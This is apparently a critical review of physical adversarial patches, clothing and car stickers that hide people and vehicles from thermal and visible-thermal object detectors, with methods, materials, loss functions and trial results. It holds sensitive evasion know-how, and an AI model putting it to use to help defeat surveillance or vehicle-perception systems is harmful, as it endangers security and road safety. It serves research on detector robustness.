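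The search multiplies each pixel's score by its mask value and maximizes the average over the image. Edge pixels count for about half as much as inner ones, so the average rises when the covered pixels form a compact shape. The term favours a single piece but doesn't guarantee one, because two compact pieces score almost as well. The team also smooths each step of the search, which removes stray pixels. The team tested the terms one after another in simulation.

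| Terms in the search | ASR | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's score only | 100% | 0.0057 |
| With the binary term | 99.60% | 0.0427 |
| With the binary and aggregation terms | 93.60% | 0.4651 |

The last aggregation value is higher than 0.43, the maximum the published formula allows, so the team must have calculated it on a slightly different scale. Even so, making the patch possible to cut out clearly reduces its effectiveness, by about six points in simulation.

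A single patch loses less than scattered pixels do between the digital design and the camera image. If blurring spoiled a rim one pixel wide around every covered area, a square 20 pixels across would keep 324 of its 400 pixels, while 400 scattered pixels would all disappear. A single patch also has to be positioned only once, instead of hundreds of times. This matters more here than in the Tsinghua work because the published Beihang search does not randomly vary the angle, size or brightness, so any tolerance of such changes comes from the patch's simple shape. The reasoning is convincing, but the team did not film a scattered version for comparison.

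### A separate search for each image

For the digital test, the team trained YOLOv3 on 7,873 of the FLIR street images and drew its targets from another 2,027. It kept only images in which the detector found the person with high confidence, so average precision (AP) started at 100 per cent. The patches lowered it to 12.05 per cent. The search adjusts the mask for one image at a time and stops once the highest score falls below the detection threshold. The ASR of 93.60 per cent is therefore the share of images for which the search succeeded, as with Hu and Shi's curves.

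The team compares its AP of 12.05 per cent with 35.88 per cent for Tsinghua's bulbs and 12.30 per cent for the 2022 clothing. The two Tsinghua figures are exactly 100 per cent minus the AP losses that Tsinghua had published, so the Beihang team very probably copied them instead of testing the designs on its own images. Zhu and colleagues had selected their images differently, and their patterns had to work on everybody, so a lead of a quarter of a point over the clothing does not show that the Beihang patch is stronger.

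A more informative test measured the effects of shape and position separately. When the team put five ordinary shapes, such as squares and triangles, in the position the computer had chosen, the attack success rate was 54.16 per cent. The optimised shape in five random positions reached 59.68 per cent. Combining the optimised shape and position raised the rate to 93.60 per cent, so neither explains the result alone.

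The team reports 0 per cent for the case with neither the optimised shape nor the optimised place. This is surprising, since random and blank patterns had a clear effect in the Tsinghua studies. The description of the experiment mentions no trial of an ordinary shape in a random place, so the 0 probably refers to images without any patch, which the team had selected because the detector found everybody in them. If so, the experiment lacks the most useful control.

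### Seven films of a pedestrian

In the physical trial, a thermal camera recorded 20 seconds of video at ten frames a second in each condition, with a person wearing the patch. The person stood indoors, 4 metres from the camera and facing it, unless the condition required otherwise, and moved within about 5 degrees of the set position. The team used a confidence threshold of 0.5.

| Condition | ASR |
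|---|---|
| Facing the camera | 94.67% |
| Turned by 10° | 92.04% |
| Turned by 20° | 89.05% |
| Turned by 30° | 83.38% |
| Distance of 6 metres | 77.25% |
| Sitting | 76.70% |
| Outdoors | 87.70% |

Each rate is a share of about 200 consecutive frames, so the "more than 90%" for pedestrians means that YOLOv3 missed a person standing almost still, 4 metres away and nearly face-on, in more than nine out of ten frames of a short film. The average over all seven conditions is about 86 per cent. Successive frames are again almost identical, and the team mentions only "the pedestrian", without stating how many people wore a patch.

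Each film changed one condition at a time. If the losses from distance and sitting multiplied, the detector would miss a seated person at 6 metres in about 63 per cent of frames, but nobody has measured this. The team also gives no ASR for the same person in ordinary clothes or with a plain patch. Its example images show the detector finding the person without the patch, which makes a complete failure of the detector unlikely, but they don't show how often it misses a person without one.

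To compare the patch with the 2022 clothing, the team raised the threshold to 0.7 and used Tsinghua's data for the clothing. The patch did better from the front, remained competitive up to 30 degrees to either side, and did about as well between 3 and 6 metres. The comparison did not cover the sides and back, where the clothing has its main advantage. The researchers suggest that several patches around the body could cover every direction, but they did not film this.

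The Beihang team also stresses that its patch takes about half an hour to make, compared with about ten hours for Tsinghua's clothing. Tsinghua reports that the clothing took seven people 15 days, so the two groups must have counted different things. The patch is quicker to make on either count. However, its design is specific to the image it came from, and if it did not work on other people, each new wearer would need another half hour of work.

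### One video of a car

The vehicle trial used a different detector, Rotated Cascade R-CNN, which draws tilted boxes that follow the direction of a car seen from above. The team filmed a car with a patch from various angles and distances, and the detector missed it in 696 of 750 frames (92.8 per cent). The miss rate varied with angle and distance much as it had for pedestrians. No physical attack on thermal vehicle detectors had yet been published for comparison.

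In the example images, the detector finds a second car in the same picture that has no patch. This is a better design than the pedestrian trial because both cars share the same camera settings, weather and moment. If the detector had found the second car in nearly all 750 frames, the patch would account for almost the whole 92.8 per cent. The team doesn't report how often the detector found the second car, and it did not test a plain patch of the same size on the car. All 750 frames come from one video, so the trial shows that the attack can work on a car but gives little idea of how often it would work on others.

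The choice of training images may matter too. For detecting vehicles from the air, the team cites VEDAI, a collection of aerial photographs whose infrared channel records reflected near-infrared light instead of heat. If the detector was trained on those images, thermal film would have been unfamiliar to it, and its confidence might have been easier to lower. It did detect the car without a patch, so it could still find vehicles, at least in the printed examples.

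### The journal version

*Infrared Adversarial Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations in the Physical World* (Wei, Yu and Huang, 2024) extends the conference paper for the *International Journal of Computer Vision*. The reported success rate of more than 90 per cent and production time of half an hour are unchanged, but the article adds an attack in which one patch fools both a visible-light detector and a thermal detector. Wei, Huang and colleagues had already presented a single patch for visible-light and thermal cameras in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-Modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023).

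### The method as a baseline

By 2026 other researchers were using the Beihang patch as a baseline. Yong and colleagues rebuilt it and two other shape-based attacks, then tested all three against YOLOv3 on about 120 people from the LLVIP night scenes. They report that their own patch hid people much better. Like the Beihang team, they chose people the detector had found with the highest confidence. They allowed each rebuilt attack the largest area given in its original paper. That rule is fair, but researchers rarely tune a rebuilt rival method as carefully as their own.

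Their main criticism concerns the mask. A grid of separate pixels is a crude way to describe an outline, and the aggregation term is needed only because nothing else holds the pixels together. Yong and colleagues describe the outline itself with a Fourier series:

$$F(t) = \sum_{k=-K}^{K} c_k\,e^{ikt},\qquad 0 \le t \le 2\pi$$

Each term moves a point around a circle at its own speed, and the sum of these movements traces the outline. The computer adjusts the numbers $c_k$, which set the size and starting angle of each circle. The curve always returns to its starting point, so the patch is in one piece from the beginning. To turn the curve into a mask, the computer calculates how many times the curve winds around each pixel, which is zero for pixels outside it. The result changes smoothly with the outline, so the search can follow the slope of the detector's score as before.

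The resulting patch achieved an ASR of more than 88 per cent at distances beyond 25 metres, at a threshold of 0.5. Beihang's ASR had already fallen to 77.25 per cent at 6 metres. The lenses may have differed, but the result shows that a patch of one shade can remain effective beyond 6 metres.

Yong and colleagues also include the Beihang group in their objection that some attacks fail when the operator lowers the threshold. The 2023 attack may fail in this way because its search stops as soon as the score is below the threshold. The digital AP of 12.05 per cent is evidence against this, because AP would have remained high if the detector had still found most people at a slightly lower threshold and ranked them above its false alarms. Measuring ASR at several thresholds on the original films would settle the question, but the 2023 paper gives each physical condition at 0.5 and uses 0.7 only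 for the comparison with clothing.

### A patch built block by block

Zhou, Li and colleagues at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an raised a more practical objection, that an irregular outline is hard to transfer accurately from the screen to a person. In *Infrared Adversarial Patch Generation Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they build the patch from equal blocks of materials with different emissivities. These materials need no power and, unlike warming or cooling pastes, do not wear out in use.

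In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. This program moves across a small grid on the person's body, one square at a time, and fills each square with one of the available greys. It is rewarded when the detector's confidence falls and penalized when the confidence rises or the program leaves the permitted area. Each new square touches the previous one, so the patch stays connected without an aggregation term.

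In simulation the patch lowered the AP of YOLOv5 from 95.7 to 45.4 per cent, with an ASR of 68.3 per cent. When the team covered the whole patch area with the darkest grey, the ASR was 33.0 per cent. The patch's arrangement of material roughly doubled the ASR of this plain covering, even though it covered less of the body. Beihang's results do not include this comparison.

The physical trial used a thermal camera attached to a phone and 112 images from three videos, at distances of 1 to 10 metres. The ASR was 75.8 per cent indoors and 79.6 per cent outdoors, both higher than in simulation. The attack weakened when the person turned. A fully covered patch left the person detectable, but the team gives no rate for this and no result for ordinary clothing, so the unfamiliar camera may again explain the higher ASR.

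Zhou and colleagues also report that their patch outperformed Beihang's in simulation. They matched the patches by the size of their smallest enclosing rectangles, but an irregular outline usually fills less of its rectangle than a cluster of square blocks does. Beihang's patch may therefore have covered less of the body, which would explain some of the difference.

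## Infrared stickers on a real car

The Tsinghua group moved from people to vehicles in its CVPR 2024 paper, *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*. The researchers put patches of aluminium film on two Mercedes saloons, and the detector Faster R-CNN missed the cars in 91.49 per cent of images, compared with 6.21 per cent when the stickers were randomly shaped. The group calls this the first infrared attack on real cars. It also says that Beihang's earlier vehicle trials used scale models without engines, which makes Beihang's high success rate on vehicles weaker evidence than it first appears.

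### What a car looks like in a thermal image

A person's body temperature is nearly constant, but a car's temperature varies widely. *Remote Detection of Idling Cars Using Infrared Imaging and Deep Networks* (2018) gives about 600 to 700 °C for the inside of a running engine and 90 to 105 °C for the coolant. A thermal camera detects only the cooler outer surface, so a running car shows a warm bonnet and a hot exhaust on a duller body. The pattern depends on how hard the engine works. In tests for *Study and Analysis of Exhaust Emission of Diesel Vehicles*, exhaust gases peaked at 240 to 270 °C when the vehicles accelerated. The electric drive in hybrids adds further heat sources, as *Augmenting a Thermal and Infrared Signature Simulation Tool* (2025) points out.

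Sun and weather also change how a car looks in infrared. A car parked in the sun can have a hotter roof than one moving at night, and a car left overnight cools to about air temperature. The windows are opaque at these wavelengths, so the camera records the temperature of the glass, not the people behind it. Iwasaki, Misumi and Nakamiya (2015), in *Robust Vehicle Detection under Various Environments to Realize Road Traffic Flow Surveillance*, describe a program that found cars by their windscreens and became less accurate in winter. Their replacement detects the heat of the tyres reflected on the road and found 92.1 per cent of vehicles across all lanes. This reflection is strongest in cold weather, when the tyres are much warmer than the road, according to *Robust Vehicle Detection under Various Environmental Conditions Using an Infrared Thermal Camera*.

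Military engineers have long used the same heat to find vehicles. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) lists engines, exhausts, tracks and sun-heated parts as signs that reveal a vehicle whose paint blends into the landscape, though special coatings can weaken these signs.

In some ways a car is easier to disguise than a person. Its body is rigid, so a sticker stays in its computed position. But a car is large, and its outline changes with the viewing angle. A pattern on the bonnet doesn't work against a camera behind the car, so an attack from all directions needs patterns on several surfaces that work both separately and together.

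### How metal film darkens warm bodywork

The stickers change the emissivity of the surface and not its temperature. The Tsinghua team gives an emissivity of about 0.1 for aluminium and 0.8 for a car's surface. If the film is as warm as the bodywork under it, and both reflect the same surroundings, the difference in the radiation that reaches the camera is

$$\Delta j = (\varepsilon_{\text{car}}-\varepsilon_{\text{film}})\,\sigma\,(T^4 - T_{\text{sur}}^4)$$

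where $T$ is the temperature of the bodywork and $T_{\text{sur}}$ that of the surroundings. For bodywork at 40 °C and surroundings at 25 °C, the difference is about 68 watts per square metre, and the film looks clearly darker. For bodywork at 27 °C it is only about 8.5, and at 25 °C it is zero.

A clear sky helps the attacker because, at these wavelengths, it appears much colder than the air near the ground. Film on a roof or bonnet reflects the sky and looks dark even when the car has been standing for hours. In an underground car park, where the ceiling and walls are as warm as the air, a car that had cooled completely would show hardly any pattern. *MEC-Patch*, which simulates vehicle patches made of several materials, claims that the contrast between emissivities stays stable from −20 to 50 °C. This is reasonable for emitted radiation alone, but reflected radiation can cancel the contrast.

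### A thermal copy of one car

The team simulated a Mercedes-Benz A200L because one of the researchers owned one. They photographed the car with a FLIR T560 thermal camera while its engine was running, then pasted the photographs onto a computer model of the car. The group later did the same for its 2026 coat, but gave the coat four thermal surfaces for different conditions, where the car had only one.

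The researchers write that their method suits any car. That is probably true, but someone would have to photograph and model each new type, and the experiment does not show how well one car's pattern works on another.

### Casting shadows to find an outline

As with Beihang's insulating patches, the computer adjusts only the outline and position of uniform dark grey areas. Beihang needed an extra term to keep the covered pixels from scattering. The Tsinghua team instead had the computer shape a solid three-dimensional body and used its shadow as the sticker's outline, because the shadow stays in one piece however the body is bent.

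In each round, the computer casts the shadows, pastes them onto the map of the car, draws the car from various angles and distances, and runs Faster R-CNN. It then changes the shapes, the angles of the shadows and their positions on the car to lower

$$L = f_{\text{obj}}(I_{\text{adv}}) + w_1L_{\text{norm}} + w_2L_{\text{edge}} + w_3L_{\text{chamfer}} + w_4L_{\text{Laplace}}$$

where $f_{\text{obj}}(I_{\text{adv}})$ is the detector's score for the car in the finished image. The other four terms keep the body smooth, and the weights $w_1$ to $w_4$ set how much each counts. $L_{\text{chamfer}}$, for example, pulls the body towards a sphere, and $L_{\text{edge}}$ keeps the edges of its facets short. $L_{\text{norm}}$ is the average of $1-\cos\alpha$ over all pairs of neighbouring facets, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the directions they face. An angle of 10 degrees adds about 0.015 to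 the average and one of 60 degrees adds 0.5, so the search avoids sharp creases, which would give the shadow a ragged edge.

The search also moves the stickers slightly, distorts their edges and varies their grey at random. Varying the grey matters because the simulation fills each sticker with a single shade. Real film partly reflects its surroundings, so its grey in an image depends on what is around it.

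The team expected a search in three dimensions to find better outlines than one on a flat surface. To test this, it adapted two Beihang attacks, the insulating patch and the later patch for visible and thermal cameras, to the car model. They fooled Faster R-CNN in 14.97 and 20.06 per cent of simulated images, about as often as random shapes (18.26 per cent) and far less often than the shadows (96.31 per cent). The researchers attribute this to the restrictions on the two patches' outlines. A simpler explanation is that both methods design a new patch for each image, as the team found by running their code, but here each had to produce a single pattern for all views. A fair test would compare the shadows with a flat outline optimised over the same views, and the paper doesn't report one.

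### Two cars, two car parks

For the physical trial, the team used two A200Ls, one black and one white, on a sunny day at about 25 °C. They tested each car with the optimised stickers, with randomly cut stickers and without stickers in turn. They filmed from various angles and distances in an outdoor and an underground car park, with the T560 on a tripod 1 to 2 metres high. They recorded 30 videos of about two minutes each and took 3,688 images from them, roughly one per second. The team set the confidence threshold at 0.6.

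The team first tried the stickers on three identical 1:24 scale models of the same car, which it warmed with hot water and filmed on a turntable. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each test.

| Car | Simulation | Scale models | Real cars, engine running | Real cars, engine off for an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised stickers | 96.31% | 84.86% | 91.49% | 88.42% |
| Random stickers | 18.26% | 35.37% | 6.21% | 5.72% |
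| No stickers | 2.10% | 19.08% | 0.66% | 1.86% |

The 85-point gap between optimised and random stickers on the real cars is larger than in any of the group's clothing trials, where it was at most about 54 points. Faster R-CNN detected more than 99 per cent of the bare cars, so poor baseline detection can't explain the gap. Other cars that happened to be in the pictures were also detected, although the team doesn't count them. The comparison assumes that the random stickers covered about as much of the car as the optimised ones, but even if they covered somewhat less, area alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

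The 3,688 images show only two cars of one type on one day, so the sample is smaller than that number suggests. The team also pools the black car with the white one, though black paint warms more in the sun and would give the film more contrast.

Switching the engine off reduced the stickers' effectiveness by only 3 points, a drop the researchers attribute to a fainter pattern. The engine mainly heats the front of the car, so the stickers on the doors and roof must have got most of their contrast elsewhere, probably from the sun and the cold sky. An hour is also too short for a car to cool fully on a warm day. The trial did not include the hardest case for the stickers, which would be a car left overnight in an underground car park.

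The attack worked less well on the scale models than on the real cars by every measure that matters to an attacker, and the detector missed even the bare models in about a fifth of the images. One reason may be that the turntable trial included steep views from above. Faster R-CNN was trained on road-level FLIR images, which would rarely have shown a car's roof. A scale model warmed with water also has a different heat pattern from a real car.

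### Six detectors the stickers were not made for

The team tested the same pattern, which was optimised only against Faster R-CNN, on six other detectors. All these figures come from the simulation, although they appear in the abstract directly after the real-car results.

| Detector | No stickers | Random stickers | Optimised stickers | Optimised minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 4.49% | 17.07% | 86.83% | 69.76 points |
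| Cascade R-CNN | 18.86% | 23.95% | 73.35% | 49.40 points |
| Libra R-CNN | 16.47% | 28.74% | 79.04% | 50.30 points |
| SSD | 15.27% | 45.81% | 95.80% | 49.99 points |
| YOLOv3 | 25.15% | 50.00% | 86.52% | 36.52 points |
| Deformable DETR | 12.28% | 23.65% | 83.83% | 60.18 points |

Unlike the 2026 clothing study, this one has controls for every detector, and the controls change the ranking. YOLOv3 missed a quarter of the bare cars and half of those with random stickers, so although it seems easy to fool, the optimised arrangement added less on it than on any other detector. The attack had its lowest success rate against Cascade R-CNN, but optimisation still added 49 points there.

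The most surprising result is for Deformable DETR, a transformer. Tsinghua's coat, optimised against a single detector, fooled the transformer-based detectors in only about 30 per cent of simulated images or fewer, but a car pattern optimised against one convolutional detector reached 83.83 per cent against Deformable DETR. The stickers may disturb more of the target, or a rigid car may be easier to attack than a person in changing poses.

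Nearly all the percentages correspond to whole numbers of images out of 334. The full set of simulated angles and distances that the team describes would produce more than 2,000 images, so the team probably used a smaller sample for this comparison. With 334 images, differences of a few percentage points mean little, but the differences between optimised and random stickers are much too large to be chance.

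### Distance, height and movement

In simulation, the stickers succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time at most distances from 1 to 8 metres and from most directions. They did worse at 2 metres and at horizontal angles of 0 and 180 degrees, which are probably the front and rear. The team suspects that the training images are the cause, which is plausible because a camera on a car mostly sees other cars from behind. The stickers are therefore probably weakest when seen from a following car.

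The range is too short for self-driving cars, the application the researchers have in mind. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs roughly 25 metres to stop, so its detector has to find an obstacle well before it is 8 metres away. The success rate for the real cars pools all distances, so it doesn't show how well the stickers work at longer range. Large stickers should stay visible from further away than the small squares on a coat, but the pattern on a car 50 metres away would still be only a few pixels high for a camera like the one that took the training images.

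The tests on full-size cars also lacked steep camera angles. The simulation included views from directly overhead, but a camera on a 2-metre tripod, 4 metres from the middle of a car, looks down at only about 18 degrees. Only the scale models were tested with a camera above them, so there is little evidence of how the stickers would perform on a full-size car seen from a mast or a drone. Other researchers have attacked detection from drones with patches designed on aerial images.

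The real cars stood in car parks with their engines idling or off. Driving heats the tyres, brakes and exhaust, which the stickers don't cover, and the airflow cools the panels they do cover. Both effects would help the detector. But a hotter bonnet would give the film more contrast, so the only way to find out whether driving would help the detector overall is a road trial. A program like the one Iwasaki and colleagues built would use only the warm reflection beside the tyres, not the bodywork.

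The team scored single images and did not test tracking. The stickers' 91.49 per cent success rate is below the 98 per cent per frame that Jia and colleagues thought necessary to make a tracker lose a car it is already following. The stickers might work better against a tracker that has not yet detected the car. But a car driving ahead shows, for minutes at a time, the side where the stickers work least well, which could give the tracker the consecutive detections it needs to start following the car.

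All seven detectors draw two-dimensional boxes on an image. Driving systems also need a car's distance and heading, and many use radar or laser scanners to measure them. Film that lowers a car's heat emission does not change the car's size or position, so these sensors would probably still detect an obstacle.

No other group appears to have repeated the trial on a full-size car. Chen and colleagues class the stickers as fixed patterns that can't adapt when the background changes, for example from a street to woodland. The objection is plausible, because the stickers have only been filmed in two car parks, but Chen and colleagues did not test them and developed their own switchable panel for people. *MEC-Patch* also leaves the stickers out of its comparison, and its own vehicle patches have only been simulated.

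## Patterns meant to fool visible and thermal cameras together

A site owner can counter thermal patterns by placing an ordinary colour camera beside the thermal one and running a detector on both images. Such a visible-thermal (RGB-T) detector seemed hard to fool because a print hardly shows in a thermal image and a cold patch under a jacket doesn't show in a colour one. Long and colleagues tested a vehicle patch in simulation. When they optimised it without calculating how its colours would look in a thermal image, it hid vehicles from a visible-light detector 41.3 per cent of the time and from a thermal one 20.7 per cent. Including that calculation raised the rates to 69.2 and 73.8 per cent.

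Several Chinese groups now design patterns to fool both visible and thermal cameras, and they report high success rates. Their definitions of success vary more than those in the thermal-only studies, because a pattern can fool one camera, each camera at different moments, or both at the same moment.

### Early, middle and late fusion

Detectors can combine visible and thermal images at different stages. Early fusion stacks the three colour channels and the single thermal channel into one four-channel input for a single network. In middle fusion, each image passes through its own layers before the network merges the intermediate results. In late fusion, two complete detectors draw their own boxes, and a rule merges the boxes and scores. An operator can also skip fusion and run two independent detectors.

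Early and middle fusion need images that line up, so that the same spot shows the same object in both. Late fusion needs only boxes that roughly overlap. One common rule for late fusion treats the two scores as independent evidence:

$$s = \frac{s_v\,s_t}{s_v\,s_t + (1-s_v)(1-s_t)}$$

where $s_v$ is the visible detector's score and $s_t$ the thermal detector's. Two scores of 0.8 combine to 0.94. If a thermal pattern lowers $s_t$ to 0.3, the combined score falls to 0.63, which is less than the colour camera gave on its own. At a threshold of 0.7, the operator would have done better without the thermal camera. If the thermal detector draws no box at all, a rule of this kind normally keeps the visible detector's 0.8, so a pattern that half fools one camera can do more damage than one that fools it completely.

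With two independent detectors, a cautious operator raises an alarm when either finds someone. The attacker then has to fool both in the same instant. Suppose the visible detector misses a person in a share $a$ of the images and the thermal detector in a share $b$. The share $m$ in which both miss lies between two limits:

$$\max(0,\ a+b-1)\ \le\ m\ \le\ \min(a,b)$$

If the visible and thermal detectors each miss a person 70 per cent of the time, both may miss the person at once anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent of the time. If a paper reports only the separate rates, or their average, readers therefore can't tell how often the person escapes both cameras.

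### One white shape for both cameras

*Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a patch that relies on its shape, which both cameras record. The patch uses aerogel, like the Beihang group's thermal-only patch. It looks plain white to a colour camera and plain dark to a thermal one, so the same outline appears in both images. The group calls this the first physical attack on both cameras at once, but that is doubtful because Tsinghua researchers had earlier combined bulbs with printed paper, and a team led by Kim had published a board-based attack on a fused detector in 2022.

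The computer draws a smooth closed curve through a ring of points and moves the points by differential evolution, the trial-and-error search that *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* also uses. It needs only the detectors' scores, not their weights. For each candidate outline and each camera, it calculates how far the score has moved towards the detection threshold $q$:

$$d = \frac{f(x) - f(x_{\text{adv}})}{f(x) - q}$$

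where $f(x)$ is the person's score without the patch and $f(x_{\text{adv}})$ the score with it. At $d = 1$ the score has just reached the threshold. The computer then ranks candidates by the smaller of the two values of $d$.

Suppose a person scores 0.9 in both images and the threshold is 0.5. One outline lowers the thermal score to 0.4 and the visible score to 0.8, which gives $d$ values of 1.25 and 0.25. Another lowers both scores to 0.6, which gives 0.75 twice. The sums are equal, but the second outline's smaller value is 0.75 and the first's is 0.25, so the search ranks the second higher. In simulation, the attack success rate (ASR) was 73.33 per cent with this rule and 50.83 per cent with a plain sum.

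The group puts the smaller $d$ into an exponential, $e^{\lambda d}$, and reports that the ASR depended strongly on $\lambda$. This is odd because the published algorithm uses only the ranking of candidates, which an exponential doesn't change. Either the program uses the value in some other way, or results vary a lot by chance between runs of the search.

The team ran the digital test on 120 image pairs from LLVIP, a collection of mostly night-time street scenes, and chose people the detectors had found reliably. An attack counted as successful only if both the visible and thermal YOLOv3 detectors missed the person. When the search could also change the patch's position, the attack success rate rose to 83.33 per cent. Against five other types of detector, it was between 67.50 and 80.00 per cent.

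Ordinary shapes, such as circles and squares, of the same size and in the same places succeeded only about 5 per cent of the time, which is good evidence that the outline matters. The paper understates how much these shapes reduce average precision (AP), because it divides the sum of five values by six. The correct average losses are about 25 per cent for the visible detector and 14 per cent for the thermal one, far below the 99 and 74 per cent for the optimised outline.

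As in the group's thermal-only work, the computer ran a new search for each image. When the team simulated a patch five pixels from its intended position, the attack success rate fell from 73.33 to 55.00 per cent.

### The second camera's price

In the physical trial, the team filmed a person for 20 seconds in each condition, with a detection threshold of 0.7.

| Condition | ASR |
|---|---|
| Facing the cameras, 4 metres, indoors | 73.50% |
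| Turned by 15° | 67.00% |
| Turned by 30° | 46.50% |
| 6 metres | 71.00% |
| Sitting | 61.50% |
| Outdoors | 57.00% |

The group's thermal-only patch had succeeded in 94.67 per cent of frames from the front and 83.38 per cent at 30 degrees, even at the lower threshold of 0.5, which is harder for the attacker. Adding a colour camera therefore lowered the success rate by at least 20 percentage points from the front and more than 35 at an angle. This is the best evidence in the Beihang work that a second camera helps the defender.

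When a person turns, a flat outline looks narrower, which spoils an attack that relies on shape alone. The team therefore optimised the outline for several viewing angles together, and reports that this raised the ASR by 30 per cent on average. For the physical trial, it gives no rate for ordinary clothes or a plain white patch, though in the example images the detectors find the person without the patch.

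Wei and colleagues also filmed a car with a patch on it. YOLOv3 missed the car in 83.50 per cent of frames at 5 metres and in 96.50 per cent at 1 metre. The closest figures are difficult to interpret because a camera 1 metre from a car captures only part of it. A vehicle detector also normally has to work from much further away.

### Printed cloth or metal film, but not both

A uniform white shape uses almost none of the information a colour camera records. A stronger attack would give the colour camera an optimised print and the thermal camera an optimised heat pattern, but the two interfere when layered. In 2023, Kim's team covered clothing with a transparent low-emissivity film, which cut the light passing through by 30 per cent and dulled the print below. Putting the print on top instead hides the heat pattern, because a thermal camera records the outermost surface, and paper over metal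 therefore shows the emissivity of paper.

In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Tsinghua researchers, with colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Chinese Institute for Brain Research, divide the surface between the two cameras. Each cell of the clothing is either printed cloth or thin metal film:

$$X_i = p_i\,[r_i,\,g_i,\,b_i,\,t_{\text{body}}] + (1-p_i)\,[r_{\text{film}},\,g_{\text{film}},\,b_{\text{film}},\,t_{\text{film}}]$$

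$X_i$ holds the three colour values and the thermal grey of cell $i$. If $p_i = 1$, the cell is cloth, the computer can choose its colour freely, and the wearer's warmth sets its thermal grey. If $p_i = 0$, the cell is film, and all four values are fixed. Neither material dims the other, but each dark thermal cell leaves one fewer cell whose colour can be chosen.

Changing a cell from cloth to film alters the colour image as well as the thermal one, so colours that suited the old arrangement may be wrong for the new one. In each round, the computer therefore picks a new random selection of about 70 per cent of the cells, fixes each as cloth or film, and adjusts only their colours. For the other cells, it freezes the colours and lets $p_i$ vary between 0 and 1. This step raised the ASR in simulation from between 46.4 and 88.4 per cent, depending on the detector, to between 98.8 and 100 per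 cent. The Gumbel-softmax, which the group had used for its 2022 clothing, reached only 22.6 to 87.8 per cent on the same task.

The team rendered a 3D model of the clothed figure from all sides, as it had for its thermal-only coat of 2026, but this time gave the model two matching surfaces, one in colour and one thermal.

### Five volunteers in groups

For the physical trial, the researchers filmed five volunteers with a phone and a FLIR thermal camera at the same time, indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall. The volunteers appeared in groups of two to four. Some wore the optimised clothing, some a random pattern of the same materials, some ordinary clothes, and some held Beihang's unified patch. The cameras covered all directions at distances of 2 to 15 metres. The team recorded 116 videos and took one image pair per second, for a total of 5,220 pairs. It counted a person as missed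 if no box with a score above 0.6 matched them.

| Item | Early fusion | Middle fusion | Late fusion | Visible alone | Thermal alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised clothing | 73.5% | 76.5% | 79.2% | 61.2% | 64.4% |
| Beihang's unified patch | 33.4% | 33.3% | 27.6% | 21.0% | 22.2% |
| Random pattern | 15.6% | 21.5% | 15.3% | 8.8% | 9.7% |
| Ordinary clothing | 15.2% | 19.6% | 15.3% | 9.4% | 11.6% |

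Filming people in different outfits together improves on most earlier trials, because they share the same light, weather and camera settings. The random pattern never beat ordinary clothing by more than 2 points, so nearly all of the 52 to 64 point gap between the optimised and random clothing comes from the arrangement. In the research group's earlier thermal-only trial, a random arrangement hid people in about a quarter of images. That trial's threshold of 0.7 may explain part of the difference.

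The clothing's average ASR fell from 99.6 per cent in simulation to 71.0 per cent on film, a drop of nearly 29 points, compared with 6 to 10 for the thermal-only coat. One likely reason is the wider range of distances, since the coat's success fell quickly beyond 8 metres and the new trial went to 15. The team reports only an average over all distances and directions for the filmed trial, so the 71 per cent doesn't show how much success varied with distance. Results by angle and distance exist only for the simulation, where the attack was effective at all 20 directions and eight distances tested, from 2.5 to 20 metres.

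The use of five volunteers and the choice of cameras also limit how far the result generalizes. A phone and a separate thermal camera have different lenses and positions, so their images line up only approximately. All three fused detectors missed people in ordinary clothes more often than either single-camera detector did, and poor alignment is a plausible cause. If so, the test makes the fused systems look weaker than they would be with a factory-built pair of sensors.

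The trial's comparison with rivals is incomplete because the team lacked the special materials to make Kim's board and Kim's coated clothing. In simulation, the board had been the strongest rival against early and middle fusion, at 31.4 and 37.2 per cent. Beihang's patch was included, but it works only from the front. Its designers measured 73.50 per cent with a person facing the cameras, while the Tsinghua figures of 21 to 33 per cent cover all directions, so the results don't contradict each other.

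### Fused detectors and separate ones

In both the simulation and the trial, the single-camera detectors were at least as hard to fool as the fused ones. The gap grows when the attacker doesn't know which system is in use. In simulation, clothing optimised against early, middle and late fusion hid the figure from a separate pair of YOLOv11 detectors only 1.0, 0.4 and 0.8 per cent of the time, respectively. Clothing optimised against the separate pair hid the figure from the three fused detectors in 61.0, 86.4 and 38.2 per cent of images. The team seems to count the pair as fooled only if both detectors miss, since its 98.4 per cent success rate for clothing optimised against the pair is lower than the rate for either detector alone.

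A likely explanation is that a network trained on both images learns to rely on agreement between them. An attacker can then succeed by making the images disagree, without making the person hard to find in either one. A detector that uses only visible images does not rely on this agreement.

An operator may be safer with two separate detectors, either of which can raise the alarm, than with one fused detector. In physical tests, the visible detector missed wearers of the optimised clothing in 61.2 per cent of images and the thermal detector missed them in 64.4 per cent, so both missed them together in somewhere between 25.6 and 61.2 per cent. If the misses were independent, the figure would be about 39 per cent, roughly half the rate for the fused detectors. Separate detectors raise more false alarms, however, because a false detection from either one triggers an alarm. Their advantage also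 shrinks at night, when the colour camera records almost nothing and can't make up for the thermal detector's misses.

The team recovered much of the loss by optimising one ensemble pattern against all four arrangements together. In simulation, the pattern succeeded at least 96.2 per cent of the time against each arrangement, and 94.8, 76.4, 97.4 and 99.0 per cent of the time against four systems it was not made for. The lowest rate was against AR-CNN, a middle-fusion detector designed for image pairs that don't line up exactly.

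### Cars seen from above

Drones often carry both a colour and a thermal camera, and armies use these drones to look for vehicles. Researchers usually test patterns on DroneVehicle, a collection of 28,439 aligned pairs of colour and thermal images taken from drones by day and night. Most of its vehicles appear at similar sizes in crowded scenes, so a pattern that works on it may fail closer up or further away.

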